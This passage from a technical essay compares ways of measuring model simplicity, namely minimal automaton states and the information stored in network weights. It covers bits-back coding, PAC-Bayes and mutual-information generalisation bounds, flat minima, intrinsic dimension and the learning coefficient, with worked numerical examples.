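Limiting the number of states and limiting the information in the weights both define simplicity in terms of memory, but they limit different kinds of memory. A model's state summarises the inputs it has received while running and changes with every input, while its weights summarise the training set and, in most deployed networks, stay fixed after training. The recurrent network that tracks parity can hold 3,200 bits in its state and 320,000 bits in the 10,000 weights that connect its 100 units to one another.

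Either memory can be small while the other is large. An image classifier such as the small Inception network from the random-label experiment carries nothing over from one photograph to the next. If each photograph counts as one input, the network therefore has a single state, whether it learned real labels or memorised 166,000 bits of random ones. The experiment showed the need for a measure that gives the two trained networks different values, but this count gives them the same value. An automaton that read each photograph pixel by pixel would need a very large number of states to memorise random labels, but finding the smallest such automaton is the hard problem described above.

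Minimal-state induction searches for a small machine, while deep learning starts with a large one and, on the information view, restricts what it absorbs from the data. In *Solomonic learning*, Stefano Soatto, a scientist at Amazon Web Services and co-author of B'MOJO, describes this as a twist on Occam's razor. He points out that weights fit the definition of a state during training, when they summarise the data seen so far. Deep learning makes this training state as large as possible instead of minimising it, as the older work did. In his view, dimension is "only an upper bound" on information, and induction depends on limiting the information.

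### The case for minimal states

The main attraction of minimal states is uniqueness. Two people who correctly apply the Myhill–Nerode method to the same rule get the same machine, so its size depends only on the rule, whereas the number of weights depends on the network someone chose. Shalizi and Crutchfield argue that statistical complexity would be arbitrary without a minimality theorem, because we could keep adding useless internal states to a model without changing its behaviour. A unique minimal form also lets us compare very different models. Riechers and Elliott (2025), in *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models*, test whether two such models generate the same process by converting both to this form.

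But the smallest model is unique only within a chosen class of models, just as the shortest description depends on the language. Riechers and Elliott's minimal form is a generalised hidden Markov model, in which the numbers used in place of probabilities may be negative as long as every observable sequence gets a proper probability. They show that a quantum memory can sometimes generate the same process with fewer dimensions than this model needs. Similarly, the theorem that causal states are minimal covers only models whose states an observer can compute from the past.

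Small machines are also easier to understand. Anyone can check from a diagram that the two-state parity machine works for strings of any length, but few people could check this from 10,000 weights. *On Binding Objects to Symbols* (Achille and Soatto, 2022) shows why having a state matters for this kind of generalisation. It proves that no feed-forward network (one without loops) built from the usual operations can tell even from odd for all whole numbers when it receives the number as a single value. Such a network divides the number line into finitely many intervals, so beyond some point it always gives the same answer. A recurrent network can tell them apart for all whole numbers with a counter, a parity flag and an end marker, by subtracting one from the counter and flipping the flag at each step.

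Rosas and colleagues study simulated worlds for testing AI agents, where a smaller simulation takes less compute to run. They find that allowing negative quasi-probabilities can shrink the model further but makes its states harder to interpret. They recommend different models for efficient simulation, for studying what an agent can learn, and for tracing the causes of a bad outcome.

The approach has worked in practice. Soatto recalls that before deep learning, his group generated moving images of waterfalls, flames, smoke and talking faces with models that had only 20 states. They could make the smoke move faster, slower or backwards. The processes they modeled were all stationary, and a small fixed state suits such processes.

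### When the memory has to grow

Soatto and his colleagues object that we rarely know beforehand how much of the past will matter. According to Zancato and colleagues, a fixed function with no state is enough if the data are independent draws from one distribution. If the process is Markov of known order, meaning that the future depends only on a known number of recent inputs, a state of fixed size can summarise the past perfectly. If the order is unknown, no memory of fixed size is optimal in general, even when the true order is finite, so the memory has to be able to grow. It will stop growing if the process has finite complexity, but the learner can't know when it has stopped.

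Choosing the fewest states that explain the data so far can discard information that later predictions need. For example, suppose a source emits 1,000 random bits and then repeats them forever. During the first 1,000 steps, the data look like coin flips, and the simplest adequate model has one state. A learner that adopts this model and discards the data will miss the repetition when it starts and must collect the same bits again over another cycle. A learner that kept all the data can find the pattern soon after the repetition begins.

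Gold described learning by enumeration in 1967. The learner lists all candidate machines in a fixed order and always guesses the first that agrees with every observation. If the true machine is on the list and the data eventually rule out all the others, the guess becomes correct and stays correct after finitely many observations. Achille and Soatto give Gold's proof that no other rule is faster on every target. But they stress that the learner may never be able to detect that its guess is final. It can't safely delete its observations, because the next one might rule out its current guess.

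The objection applies more to fixing the size of the state in advance than to minimality itself. Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorems allow infinitely many causal states and assume the probabilities are known. A learner could keep all the data and recompute the smallest machine as evidence arrives. It would then predict from a small state, but its total memory would still grow with the data.

B'MOJO is a design for language models that follows from this argument. It builds on stochastic realisation theory, the branch of control theory that constructs models of random sequences. In that theory, a model is optimal when its prediction errors are unpredictable, since any pattern left in the errors would be information that the model's state failed to capture. The design combines three kinds of memory: an exact copy of the most recent tokens, a fixed-size state in which older information gradually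 fades, and a store of older tokens that the model predicted poorly. A large error suggests that a token contained new information, so the model saves the token in case it matters later.

The experiments support the claim that a small fixed state limits recall. In one test, models read a list of random keys and values and then had to return the value for a given key. A transformer, which keeps every token in its window exactly, scored 100%. Mamba, which relies on a fading state of fixed size, did better when that size was larger. The table gives the accuracy of models with 790 million parameters on three long-text tasks.

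| Model | SWDE | Scrolls, Qasper | Scrolls, NarrativeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, full window | 61.2% | 14.8% | 12.3% |
| Mamba, fading state | 17.4% | 12.4% | 9.6% |
| B'MOJO without stored tokens | 22.6% | 12.8% | 9.7% |
| B'MOJO with stored tokens | 23.4% | 11.1% | 7.6% |

The transformer did best on all three tasks, and by a wide margin on SWDE, where the answer depends on recalling exact details. The stored tokens added less than a point on SWDE and lowered accuracy on the other two tasks. Zancato and colleagues capped the number of stored tokens in these experiments, so the results don't test a memory that can keep growing.

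## The case for limiting information in the weights

A network with many weights can still be simple if those weights hold little information about the training data. Hinton and van Camp (1993) turned this idea into a training method in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They argued that a network generalises well if its weights contain much less information than the correct outputs for its training examples.

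To measure the information, they imagined a sender and a receiver who both have the training images, but only the sender has the labels. The sender trains a network, transmits its weights, and then transmits corrections for its errors, so that the receiver can work out every label exactly. Under the minimum description length principle, the best network is the one that makes the whole message shortest. A network that has memorised random labels needs no corrections, but its weights take at least as many bits to send as the labels themselves.

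The simplest code for the weights rounds them all to the same precision and assumes that they follow a bell curve around zero. The number of bits needed to encode a weight then grows with its square, so minimising the message length amounts to weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. Hinton and van Camp called the uniform precision a "terrible waste of bits" because some weights can change considerably without affecting the network's predictions and so need only rough values.

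### The cost of a noisy weight

A noisy weight has a distribution instead of a single value. The sender and receiver agree beforehand on a prior P, such as a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s. Training produces a posterior Q with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A random draw from Q takes many bits to send because it has many digits, most of which are noise. The bits-back argument shows how the sender recovers the bits used for the noise.

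1. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick a precise value from Q, rounded to a very fine grid.
2. The sender transmits this value with the code built for P.
3. The sender transmits the corrections, and the receiver works out all the labels.
4. The receiver now has the full training set, reruns the sender's learning algorithm and obtains Q.
5. From Q and the transmitted value, the receiver works out which random bits the sender used.

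Those random bits could have been any other message that the sender wanted to transmit, so they count as a refund. Suppose Q has mean s and width s/16, and the grid spacing is s/1024. Step 2 costs 12.05 bits on average and the refund is 8.05 bits, which leaves a net cost of 4 bits. A grid 1,024 times finer would add 10 bits to both the cost and the refund. In general, the net cost is the KL divergence from the prior to the posterior, which for these Gaussians is

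KL(Q‖P) = ln(s/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/(2s²) − ½.

This formula uses natural logarithms, so the result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For a precise weight, halving σ adds about one bit. A weight whose posterior equals its prior adds no bits.

The whole message then has length KL(Q‖P) plus the expected length of the labels when encoded using weights drawn from Q. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) calls this the variational code. More noise in the weights shortens their part of the message but lengthens the part that encodes the labels, and training adjusts Q to minimize the total.

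*Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces the bits-back idea to work by Wallace in 1990. *Minimal Random Code Learning* (2018) points out that the sender recovers the bits only by transmitting the labels along with the weights, and that it is unclear whether the weights alone could be compressed to the same size. *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression* (2017) adds that the receiver must already know the prior. The KL divergence is therefore not the size of a file that could store the network. The guarantees on test error described below don't depend on the transmission scheme.

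### The term that rewards memorising

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, explained why training might need a limit on information. Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, the number of bits it takes to encode the training labels using the network's predicted probabilities. Let x and y be the training inputs and labels, which together make up D. Let w be the trained weights and θ the unknown properties of the source that generated the data. Averaged over sources, training sets and training runs, the cross-entropy equals

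H(y|x,θ) + I(θ;y|x,w) + KL(p(y|x,w)‖q(y|x,w)) − I(y;w|x,θ).

- H(y|x,θ) is the intrinsic error, the uncertainty about the labels that would remain for someone who knew the source.
- I(θ;y|x,w) is what the labels could still teach about the source to someone who already had the weights.
- The KL divergence is the cost of using the network's predictions, q, instead of the best predictions, p, that anyone could make from the same weights.
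- I(y;w|x,θ) is the information about the labels that the weights hold beyond what follows from the source. This is memorised information, and it has a minus sign.

The proof starts from the fact that cross-entropy equals the remaining uncertainty H(y|x,w) plus the KL divergence. This uncertainty equals the intrinsic error plus I(θ;y|x,w), because θ is unknown, minus I(y;w|x,θ), because w is known.

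With 50,000 random labels in ten classes, the intrinsic error is about 166,000 bits and the labels contain no information about the source. A network that gives every class a probability of 10% has a cross-entropy of 166,000 bits. If it memorises every label, the last term also reaches 166,000 bits and the cross-entropy falls to zero. So training that minimises only cross-entropy rewards memorising.

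Adding the last term back would cancel the reward, but computing it requires θ, and Achille and Soatto consider this at least as hard as the learning problem itself. They add a larger quantity instead, the total information I(w;D), which can't be smaller than the memorised part. The new training objective is

cross-entropy + β·I(w;D).

Here β is the penalty per bit stored in the weights. Memorising one random ten-class label saves 3.32 bits of cross-entropy and adds 3.32 bits of information, so it lowers the objective only if β is below 1. A real pattern can be worth learning at a much higher β, because the weights store it once and it helps with many examples. A pattern that takes 1,000 bits and saves half a bit on each of 50,000 examples lowers the objective for any β below 25. In experiments with random labels, Achille and Soatto found a sharp change near β = 1. With β = 1 and a KL divergence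 in place of I(w;D), the objective equals Hinton and van Camp's message length.

Learning the source takes at most H(θ) bits in the weights, regardless of the number of examples, n, while memorising the labels takes an amount proportional to n. Extra weights therefore do no harm if training stores no information in them. Achille and Soatto conclude that overparameterised networks don't contradict the old rule that complex models overfit, "if one measures complexity by the information content, and not the dimensionality". The number of weights, d, is then only an upper limit on complexity. The argument is most convincing when H(θ) is small compared with the information needed to memorise the labels. If a source has an endless supply of rare special cases, the useful information may also keep growing with n.

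The objective is a form of information bottleneck, a trade-off between accuracy and information that Naftali Tishby and co-authors introduced in 1999. Earlier deep learning research had applied the bottleneck to activations, the values that a network's units take for a particular input. Achille and Soatto linked information in the weights to information in the activations by proving that, in their model, noise in a layer's weights limits how much the layer can pass on about its input. If the layer still passes on everything relevant to the label, the information it loses must be irrelevant variation, such as the background of a photograph.

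They tested this on handwritten digits with ten small squares placed at random over each image. As β increased, the classifier's activations held less information about the squares but roughly as much about the digit. The estimates came from a second trained network and their accuracy isn't guaranteed, but they suggest one way that storing less could help on new data.

### Two bounds on the generalisation gap

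Achille and Soatto's four terms involve a source that nobody knows. The PAC-Bayes bound avoids this problem. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

gap ≤ √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ].

David McAllester proved the first bounds of this type in the late 1990s, and Andreas Maurer later tightened them to this form. The gap here is the average test error minus the average training error of networks with weights drawn at random from Q.

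Like the Occam bound, it assumes that the examples are independent draws from one source and that P doesn't depend on the data. The error on each example must also lie between 0 and 1. Q can be any distribution, no matter how training found it.

The proof resembles that of the Occam bound. For weights chosen in advance, large gaps are rare enough that the average of e^(2n·gap²) over training sets is at most 2√n. The same limit holds if we also average over weights drawn from P. Markov's inequality limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, so the average over P exceeds 2√n/δ for at most a fraction δ of training sets. To move from P to Q, we use the fact that the average of any quantity f under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under P. Setting f = 2n·gap² gives the bound.

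The Occam bound is nearly a special case. If P gives a rule probability 2^(−L) and Q gives it probability 1, the KL divergence is L ln 2, and the only remaining difference is the slightly larger second term.

Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, use another of McAllester's versions, which applies to a loss between 0 and 1 and any fixed β above ½:

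test loss ≤ [ training loss + (β/n)(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) ] / (1 − 1/(2β)).

Both losses are averages per example. For a given β, the right-hand side is smallest when the total training loss plus β·KL(Q‖P) is smallest. So penalising information during training minimises an upper bound on the test loss.

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved a bound that uses mutual information. For errors between 0 and 1 and information in nats, it is

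average gap ≤ √[ I(w;D) / (2n) ].

The bound also assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same source. It doesn't require a choice of prior, and the loss can be unbounded if extreme values are rare enough. However, the bound covers only the average gap over all the training sets that the source might have produced, so the gap for a particular set could be larger. I(w;D) also depends on the unknown source, so it can't be calculated from a single training set.

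Averaged over training sets, KL(Q‖P) equals I(w;D) plus the KL divergence between the average posterior and P. The best prior is therefore the average posterior, because with any other P the averaged KL(Q‖P) is larger than I(w;D).

### An example with a million weights

Suppose a network has a million weights, each with a Gaussian prior of mean zero and width s. After training, 990,000 of them still have this distribution, which means that we could redraw them all at random and the network would, on average, perform as well as the training error indicates. The other 10,000 have mean s and width s/16. Each of these costs

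ln 16 + (1/256 + 1)/2 − ½ ≈ 2.7745 nats,

or about 4 bits, as in the bits-back example. The total is 27,745 nats. With a million training examples and δ = 0.05, the term ln(2√n/δ) is only 10.6, so

gap ≤ √[ (27,745 + 10.6) / 2,000,000 ] ≈ 0.12.

If the noisy network has a 5% error rate on its training set, we can be 95% confident that its test error is below 17%. Counting 32 bits for every weight instead gives 22.2 million nats and a limit of 3.3, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

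The KL divergence doesn't include any extra bits for identifying which 10,000 weights are informative. A list of their positions would take about 80,800 bits, twice as many as the weights themselves. The bits-back scheme doesn't need the list, because the sender transmits a value for every weight and recovers all the bits used for those that still follow the prior.

The amount of data matters as much as the information. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the same 27,745 nats would limit the gap only to 0.53. The example also assumes that most of the weights tolerate a lot of noise. This has to be measured in real networks, and Dziugaite and Roy obtained limits below 100% for some small ones in 2017.

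### Why flat minima need fewer bits

Developers rarely include the β·I(w;D) penalty when they train networks. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that this seems to undermine their theory, but they argue that stochastic gradient descent already limits the information in the weights because it tends to find flat minima.

A minimum is a setting of the weights where no small change lowers the loss. It is flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away, and sharp if it rises quickly. Achille and Soatto credit Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber with suggesting early on that flat minima contain less information, because one can store their weights at lower precision.

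The saving is easy to calculate for one weight. Near a minimum, moving the weight by a distance e raises the total training loss by about ½he², where h is the curvature. Noise of width σ therefore raises it by ½hσ² on average, but also makes the weight cheaper to describe. With a Gaussian prior of width s and a price of β per nat, the best compromise is

σ² = β / (h + β/s²).

If h is large, dividing it by four doubles the noise that the weight can tolerate and saves about one bit. If h is zero, σ equals s, and the weight holds no information if its mean is also zero, like the 990,000 idle weights in the example. Achille and colleagues solve the same problem for all the weights together, using the Hessian, the matrix that describes the curvature in every direction.

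Stochastic gradient descent favours flat minima because each small batch gives a slightly different estimate of the best direction, and this randomness can push the weights out of a sharp minimum more easily than a flat one. According to Achille and colleagues, stochastic gradient descent in effect minimises the loss plus a penalty on sharpness, which is stronger with larger steps and smaller batches. They trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with several batch sizes. After 30 passes through the data, the networks trained with small batches had much lower Fisher information, which approximates the curvature of the loss once a network fits most of its examples.

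The formula for how long the weights take to escape from a valley assumes noise of equal strength in every direction, which isn't true of stochastic gradient descent. Later work extends the formula. But stochastic gradient descent only tends to favor flat minima, and we can't infer from this tendency how many bits a trained network holds.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh and co-authors argued in *Sharp minima can generalize for deep nets* (2017) that flatness can't explain generalisation by itself. They used the same rescaling of ReLU units that causes trouble for BIC. It leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the curvature. If we multiply a unit's incoming weights by 4 and divide its outgoing weights by 4, the curvature falls to a sixteenth for the incoming weights and becomes 16 times larger for the outgoing ones. Larger factors can make a minimum as sharp as we like without affecting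 the test error.

Achille and Soatto answer that a flat minimum implies low information, but not the reverse. A sharp minimum that generalises well is therefore consistent with their theory.

This protects the theorem, but rescaling also changes the KL divergence. If one incoming and one outgoing weight each have mean s and width s/16, their combined KL divergence is 5.5 nats. Rescaling by 4 gives the incoming weight mean 4s and width s/4, and the outgoing weight mean s/4 and width s/64. With the same prior, their combined KL divergence rises to 12.6 nats. When all the weights into and out of the unit are rescaled this way, the noisy network still computes the same functions with the same probabilities, so the lower KL divergence bounds the gap for both versions. But someone who measured only the rescaled network would get an unnecessarily weak guarantee.

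Achille and Soatto remove the dependence on scale by using a log-uniform prior, under which a weight is as likely to lie between 1 and 2 as between 100 and 200, and by making the noise proportional to the size of the weight. The information in a weight then depends on the curvature of the loss multiplied by the square of the weight, and rescaling leaves this product unchanged. But the total probability under this prior is infinite, so the KL divergence contains an arbitrary constant, which Achille and Soatto acknowledge makes the PAC-Bayes bound vacuous. The Gaussian prior does give a real guarantee, but one that depends on scale.

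### When training is deterministic

Mutual information also has a problem when training involves no randomness. The training set then determines the weights exactly, so every digit of every weight counts as information about the data. I(w;D) could be as high as 32 bits per weight at 32-bit precision, and it can be infinite for real-valued weights.

This can happen with a single parameter. Suppose we average 100 independent measurements from a Gaussian source with a standard deviation of 1 to estimate its mean. The average is a real number whose digits all depend on the data, so I(w;D) is infinite and so is Xu and Raginsky's bound, even though the average is a good estimate. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 obscures mostly the digits that matter little to the estimate's accuracy. The information drops to half a bit, while the typical error rises only from 0.10 to 0.14.

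The KL divergence has the same problem if the posterior puts all its probability on one exact setting of the weights. *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning* (2017) notes that infinitely precise weights have an entropy of minus infinity, so describing them under a continuous prior takes infinitely many bits.

The 2019 definition by Achille and colleagues deals with this by adding noise when measuring the information, so that training itself can be deterministic. We first fix a prior P. After training, for a chosen β, we find the distribution Q that minimises

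expected training loss under Q + β·KL(Q‖P).

The information in the weights at level β is KL(Q‖P) for this best Q. In practice, Q can be a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with as much noise as the trade-off set by β allows. Achille and colleagues call P and Q the "pre-distribution" and "post-distribution" because they are choices of code and don't require anyone to believe that the weights are random. The definition needs only one training set, and it gives a finite value if the prior is proper and the family of noise distributions is suitable.

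The amount of information depends on β. In the approximation for flat minima, reducing β to a quarter of its value adds about one bit for every informative weight. Another limitation is that the PAC-Bayes bound applies to the network with noise added, but people normally use the network without noise. Achille and colleagues concede that describing the millions of weights in a typical network takes far more bits than describing the labels, so such a network fails Hinton and van Camp's original test. They therefore attach more importance to how the information changes with β than to its value at any single β.

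### What is arbitrary about the prior

*The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (2019), by Achille and co-authors, shows that three choices of prior lead to three familiar measures.

- A universal prior gives each setting of the weights a probability that falls exponentially with its Kolmogorov complexity. For exact weights, the information then equals that complexity up to a constant, but nobody can compute it in general.
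- An adapted prior is the average posterior over all possible training sets. The average information is then I(w;D), which requires knowing how likely each training set is.
- A Gaussian prior, together with Gaussian noise, gives a measure based on Fisher information, which is practical to estimate for large networks.

These measures can differ greatly. Achille and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent to estimate the mean of 100 numbers through a single parameter, which they designed so that several of its values gave the same estimate. The mutual information was about 4 nats. Even with the best Gaussian prior, the Gaussian measure was between 4,000 and 5,000 nats.

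The width of the prior also matters, as the network with a million weights shows. In the table, the 10,000 informative weights always have mean s and width s/16.

| Width of prior | Width of the idle weights' noise | Information in nats | Limit on gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | s | 27,745 | 0.12 |
| 10s | s | 1,835,311 | 0.96 |
| 10s | 10s | 45,802 | 0.15 |

With the wider prior, each of the 990,000 idle weights adds 1.8 nats of information because its noise covers a narrower range than the prior. Increasing the noise in these weights tenfold removes this information, but only works if the network can still perform its task with that much noise.

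The shape of the prior can make a similar difference. Hinton and van Camp considered weights that all lie close to either 0 or 1. If the noise has width 0.01 and the two values are equally common, each weight holds one bit of information under a prior with a matching peak at each value, but about 5.6 bits under the best single Gaussian. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) relies on a prior with several peaks. It constructs transformers that store a program in their weights and proves that the information in the weights is at most the length of the program plus a constant that doesn't depend on the program.

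Hinton and van Camp let training adjust the mean and width of the prior, and remarked that this was "a funny kind of prior". They ignored the bits needed to transmit these two numbers, which are negligible in a long message. The PAC-Bayes bound allows something similar if we list the candidate priors in advance and divide δ among them. A list of 1,000 widths adds only ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, so the choice of width need not be a serious problem. But fitting a separate mean for every weight could add as many nats as describing the network, because the list would have to cover every combination of means.

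We must choose the form of the prior, its centre, the type of noise and the value of β. These choices don't invalidate the PAC-Bayes bound, though a poor prior loosens it. But as a measure of simplicity, the number of bits depends on the prior as well as the network, so it is not unique in the way the smallest automaton is. With a prior centred on zero, a network whose weights are near zero counts as simple. If we instead centre the prior on the weights of an existing network, the near-zero network may count as complex, and a slightly modified copy of the existing network counts as simpler.

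## Why parameter count is only an upper bound on information

Suppose a network has d weights and a computer stores each one in b bits. Each weight then has 2^b possible values, so the network has 2^(db) possible settings. The entropy of the trained weights, H(w), is at most db bits, and it reaches that figure only if every setting is equally likely. It follows from the definition of mutual information that

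I(w;D) = H(w) − H(w|D) ≤ H(w) ≤ d·b.

Mutual information is the same in both directions, so we can also start from the data:

I(w;D) = H(D) − H(D|w) ≤ H(D).

The weights therefore can't hold more information than they have room for, or more than the training set contains.

The capacity of the weights and the information in the training data both limit how much a network can memorise, and either limit can be the lower one. The small Inception network has room for 53 million bits at 32 bits per weight, but the 50,000 random labels contain only 166,000 bits, so the labels set the limit. For large language models, the weights usually set it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters (about 32 GB) and 15 trillion training tokens (about 7 TB). The weights have room for 256 billion bits, or 0.017 bits per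 training token, which is far too little to reproduce most of the text word for word.

The limit d·b also applies to the KL divergence if the prior makes all 2^(db) settings equally likely, because the divergence is then d·b minus the entropy of the posterior. If the prior gives the trained weights a very low probability, the KL divergence can exceed d·b.

### Why the weights need finite precision

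Without a limit on b, the number of weights doesn't limit information. For example, we could write the class of each CIFAR-10 training image as a digit from 0 to 9 and string the 50,000 digits together after a decimal point. That single number would contain every label. ReLU units can use information packed this way, because Bartlett and colleagues constructed a ReLU network that reads stored labels from the digits of a weight.

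Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, assumes fixed precision partly for this reason when relating the size of the weights to program length. He cites Hava Siegelmann's work showing that networks with real-valued weights can be more powerful than a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

Some theorems show that a network can memorise far more labels than it has parameters, but this stays within the d·b limit because each parameter holds many bits. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) proves that a transformer needs only about √N parameters to memorise N labelled sequences, ignoring logarithmic factors. N random yes-or-no labels contain N bits, so each parameter must hold about √N bits. For a million labels, this means roughly 1,000 parameters with 1,000 bits each. The paper therefore also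 tracks how many bits each parameter needs.

### Where the unused room comes from

Even with finite precision, the information a trained network holds about its data can be far below d·b. One reason is that training starts from random weights, and this randomness adds to H(w) but is independent of the data. If a developer freezes all but 10,000 of a network's million 16-bit weights before training, the network can hold at most 160,000 bits about the data, although its weights take up 16 million bits.

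Weights that move only slightly during training also hold little information about the data. Suppose a weight starts at random at one of 65,536 equally likely values, and training shifts it by one of four equally likely small amounts, depending on the data. Someone who knows the starting value can learn 2 bits about the data from the final value, but without the starting value they learn almost nothing, because nearly every final value is equally likely under all four shifts.

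Another reason is that many settings of the weights compute the same function. A network for recognising handwritten digits that Li, Farkhoor and colleagues studied in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) has two hidden layers of 200 units each and 199,210 weights, which take up 6.4 million bits at 32 bits each. We can reorder the units in a layer without changing the output if we move their weights with them. Each layer has 200! possible orders, so specifying the order of both takes about 2,490 bits, and in ordinary training the random initialisation determines that order. If the units are ReLUs, we can also rescale each unit's weights without changing the output, which adds one free number per unit, or 12,800 bits for all 400.

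Reordering and rescaling hidden units together account for only about 0.2% of the weights' storage capacity. The essay *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to singular learning theory, describes such symmetries as less interesting than redundancy that depends on what the network has learned. For example, if all the weights out of a hidden unit are zero, the weights into it have no effect. A unit in the first layer of Li and colleagues' network has 785 incoming weights, including its threshold, at 32 bits each, so a single idle unit frees 25,120 bits, more than reordering and rescaling combined.

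### Training in a random subspace

Li and colleagues also tested directly how few adjustable numbers a network needs. They wrote the weights as

w = w₀ + Pz,

where w₀ is the random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix and z is a list of k numbers. Training could change only z, so the weights stayed in a random k-dimensional subspace. Li and colleagues increased k until the network reached 90% of the accuracy of ordinary training, and called this value of k the intrinsic dimension.

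"Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" gives an example with 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100, where the weights in each group must add up to a given number. These ten conditions leave 990 directions free, so a random ten-dimensional subspace almost certainly contains a solution.

For the digit network, the intrinsic dimension was about 750. Anyone with the two random seeds that generate w₀ and P can rebuild all 199,210 weights from 750 trained numbers. The seeds don't depend on the data, so the network trained in this subspace holds at most 750 × 32 = 24,000 bits about its training set, less than 0.4% of d·b.

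Li and colleagues trained 20 fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers and 50 to 400 units per layer. The largest had 24.1 times as many weights as the smallest, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, and they thought much of that variation might be noise. So nearly all the extra weights added only redundant directions.

Ninety percent of normal accuracy may be an easy target for digits, one that very small networks could also reach, so Li and colleagues trained 1,000 small networks in the ordinary way for comparison. Fully connected networks consistently needed more trainable numbers than the random subspaces to reach the same accuracy, while some convolutional networks came close to matching the subspaces. The measured intrinsic dimension depends heavily on the threshold, and was sometimes nearly as high as the number of weights when the required accuracy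 was that of a well-tuned network.

The measurement also depends on tolerating some error. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines the intrinsic dimension as the smallest k for which a random k-dimensional plane is certain to meet the set of perfect solutions. If that set is bounded, a random plane with fewer dimensions than the full space always has some chance of missing it, so the intrinsic dimension equals the number of weights, however simple the task. The paper suggests allowing a small chance of missing, or also counting settings close to a solution.

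Later experiments found even smaller values. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), networks for solving differential equations reached the same loss in a random ten-dimensional subspace as in ordinary training, though more slowly. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, cite a result by Aghajanyan and co-authors, who adapted RoBERTa, a 335-million-parameter language model, to a new task by adjusting only 200 numbers and reached 90% of the performance of adjusting all the weights. Those 200 numbers describe what the model had to add for the new task, and Urdshals and colleagues note that their relation to the complexity of the whole pretrained model is unclear.

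Subspace training shows how little information is enough for a good solution, but it doesn't measure how much a network stores in ordinary training, when all the weights can change.

### The learning coefficient

We can also measure how precisely the data determine the weights. Suppose we accept any weight setting whose loss is within ε of the best possible, and that a share V(ε) of all settings qualifies. Specifying that the weights lie in this group takes −ln V(ε) nats.

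In an ordinary statistical model, where the loss rises quadratically, each weight must lie within a distance proportional to √ε of its best value, so V(ε) shrinks like ε^(d/2). If the loss stays flat in some directions, V(ε) shrinks more slowly. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory gives the general form for small ε:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(m−1).

Here c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. With n training examples, the data can't reliably distinguish settings whose losses differ by much less than 1/n. Setting ε = 1/n gives the cost of describing the weights as precisely as the data justify:

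λ ln n − (m−1) ln ln n + a bounded amount.

For an ordinary model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives the BIC penalty. For neural networks, λ can be much smaller than d/2 but never larger, because a smooth loss can't rise faster than quadratically near its minimum. The number of weights therefore sets only an upper limit on the penalty.

Two weights are enough to see the difference. Suppose a network outputs w₁w₂x for an input x, and the correct output is always zero. The squared error is then proportional to w₁²w₂², which is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best settings form a cross. Let both weights range from −1 to 1 and take w₁²w₂² as the loss. It is at most ε when |w₁w₂| ≤ √ε. If |w₁| is below √ε, any w₂ qualifies, and otherwise only a share √ε/|w₁| of the values does. Adding up both cases gives

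V(ε) = √ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)).

The power of ε is ½ and there is one logarithmic factor, so λ = ½ and m = 2. The table compares this loss with two others at n = 10,000.

| Loss | λ | m | Share of settings within 1/n | Exact cost, −ln V | Leading terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² (ordinary) | 1 | 1 | 0.008% | 9.5 nats | 9.2 nats |
| w₁² (w₂ has no effect) | ½ | 1 | 1% | 4.6 nats | 4.6 nats |
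| w₁²w₂² | ½ | 2 | 5.6% | 2.9 nats | 2.4 nats |

All three models have two weights, but the third needs only about a quarter as much information as the first. It needs even less than a model in which one weight has no effect, because either weight can vary freely when the other is close to zero.

The complexity also depends on what the network has to learn. If the correct output is x/2 instead of zero, the solutions satisfy w₁w₂ = ½ and form two smooth curves. The learning coefficient λ is still ½, but the multiplicity m falls to 1, so the leading-order complexity of the same network rises from 2.4 to 4.6 nats.

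### From the learning coefficient to compression

Urdshals and colleagues constructed a code for data based on this quantity. The sender and receiver share a network architecture and a finite list of functions it can compute. Every function the network can compute is close to one on the list, and functions that take up more of the space of weights get shorter codes. The sender transmits the code for one function, then the data encoded using that function. Urdshals and colleagues proved that if the examples are independent and some setting of the weights matches the true source exactly, the message is longer than the ideal one, which requires knowing the source, by λ ln n − (m−1) ln ln n plus a bounded amount.

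A less formal argument connects λ to the practical technique of quantisation, which saves memory by rounding the weights to a limited set of values. If a small cube of side h around the trained weights has to fit inside the region where the loss is within ε, its volume h^d can't exceed roughly ε^λ. The number of bits needed per weight is therefore about

(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε).

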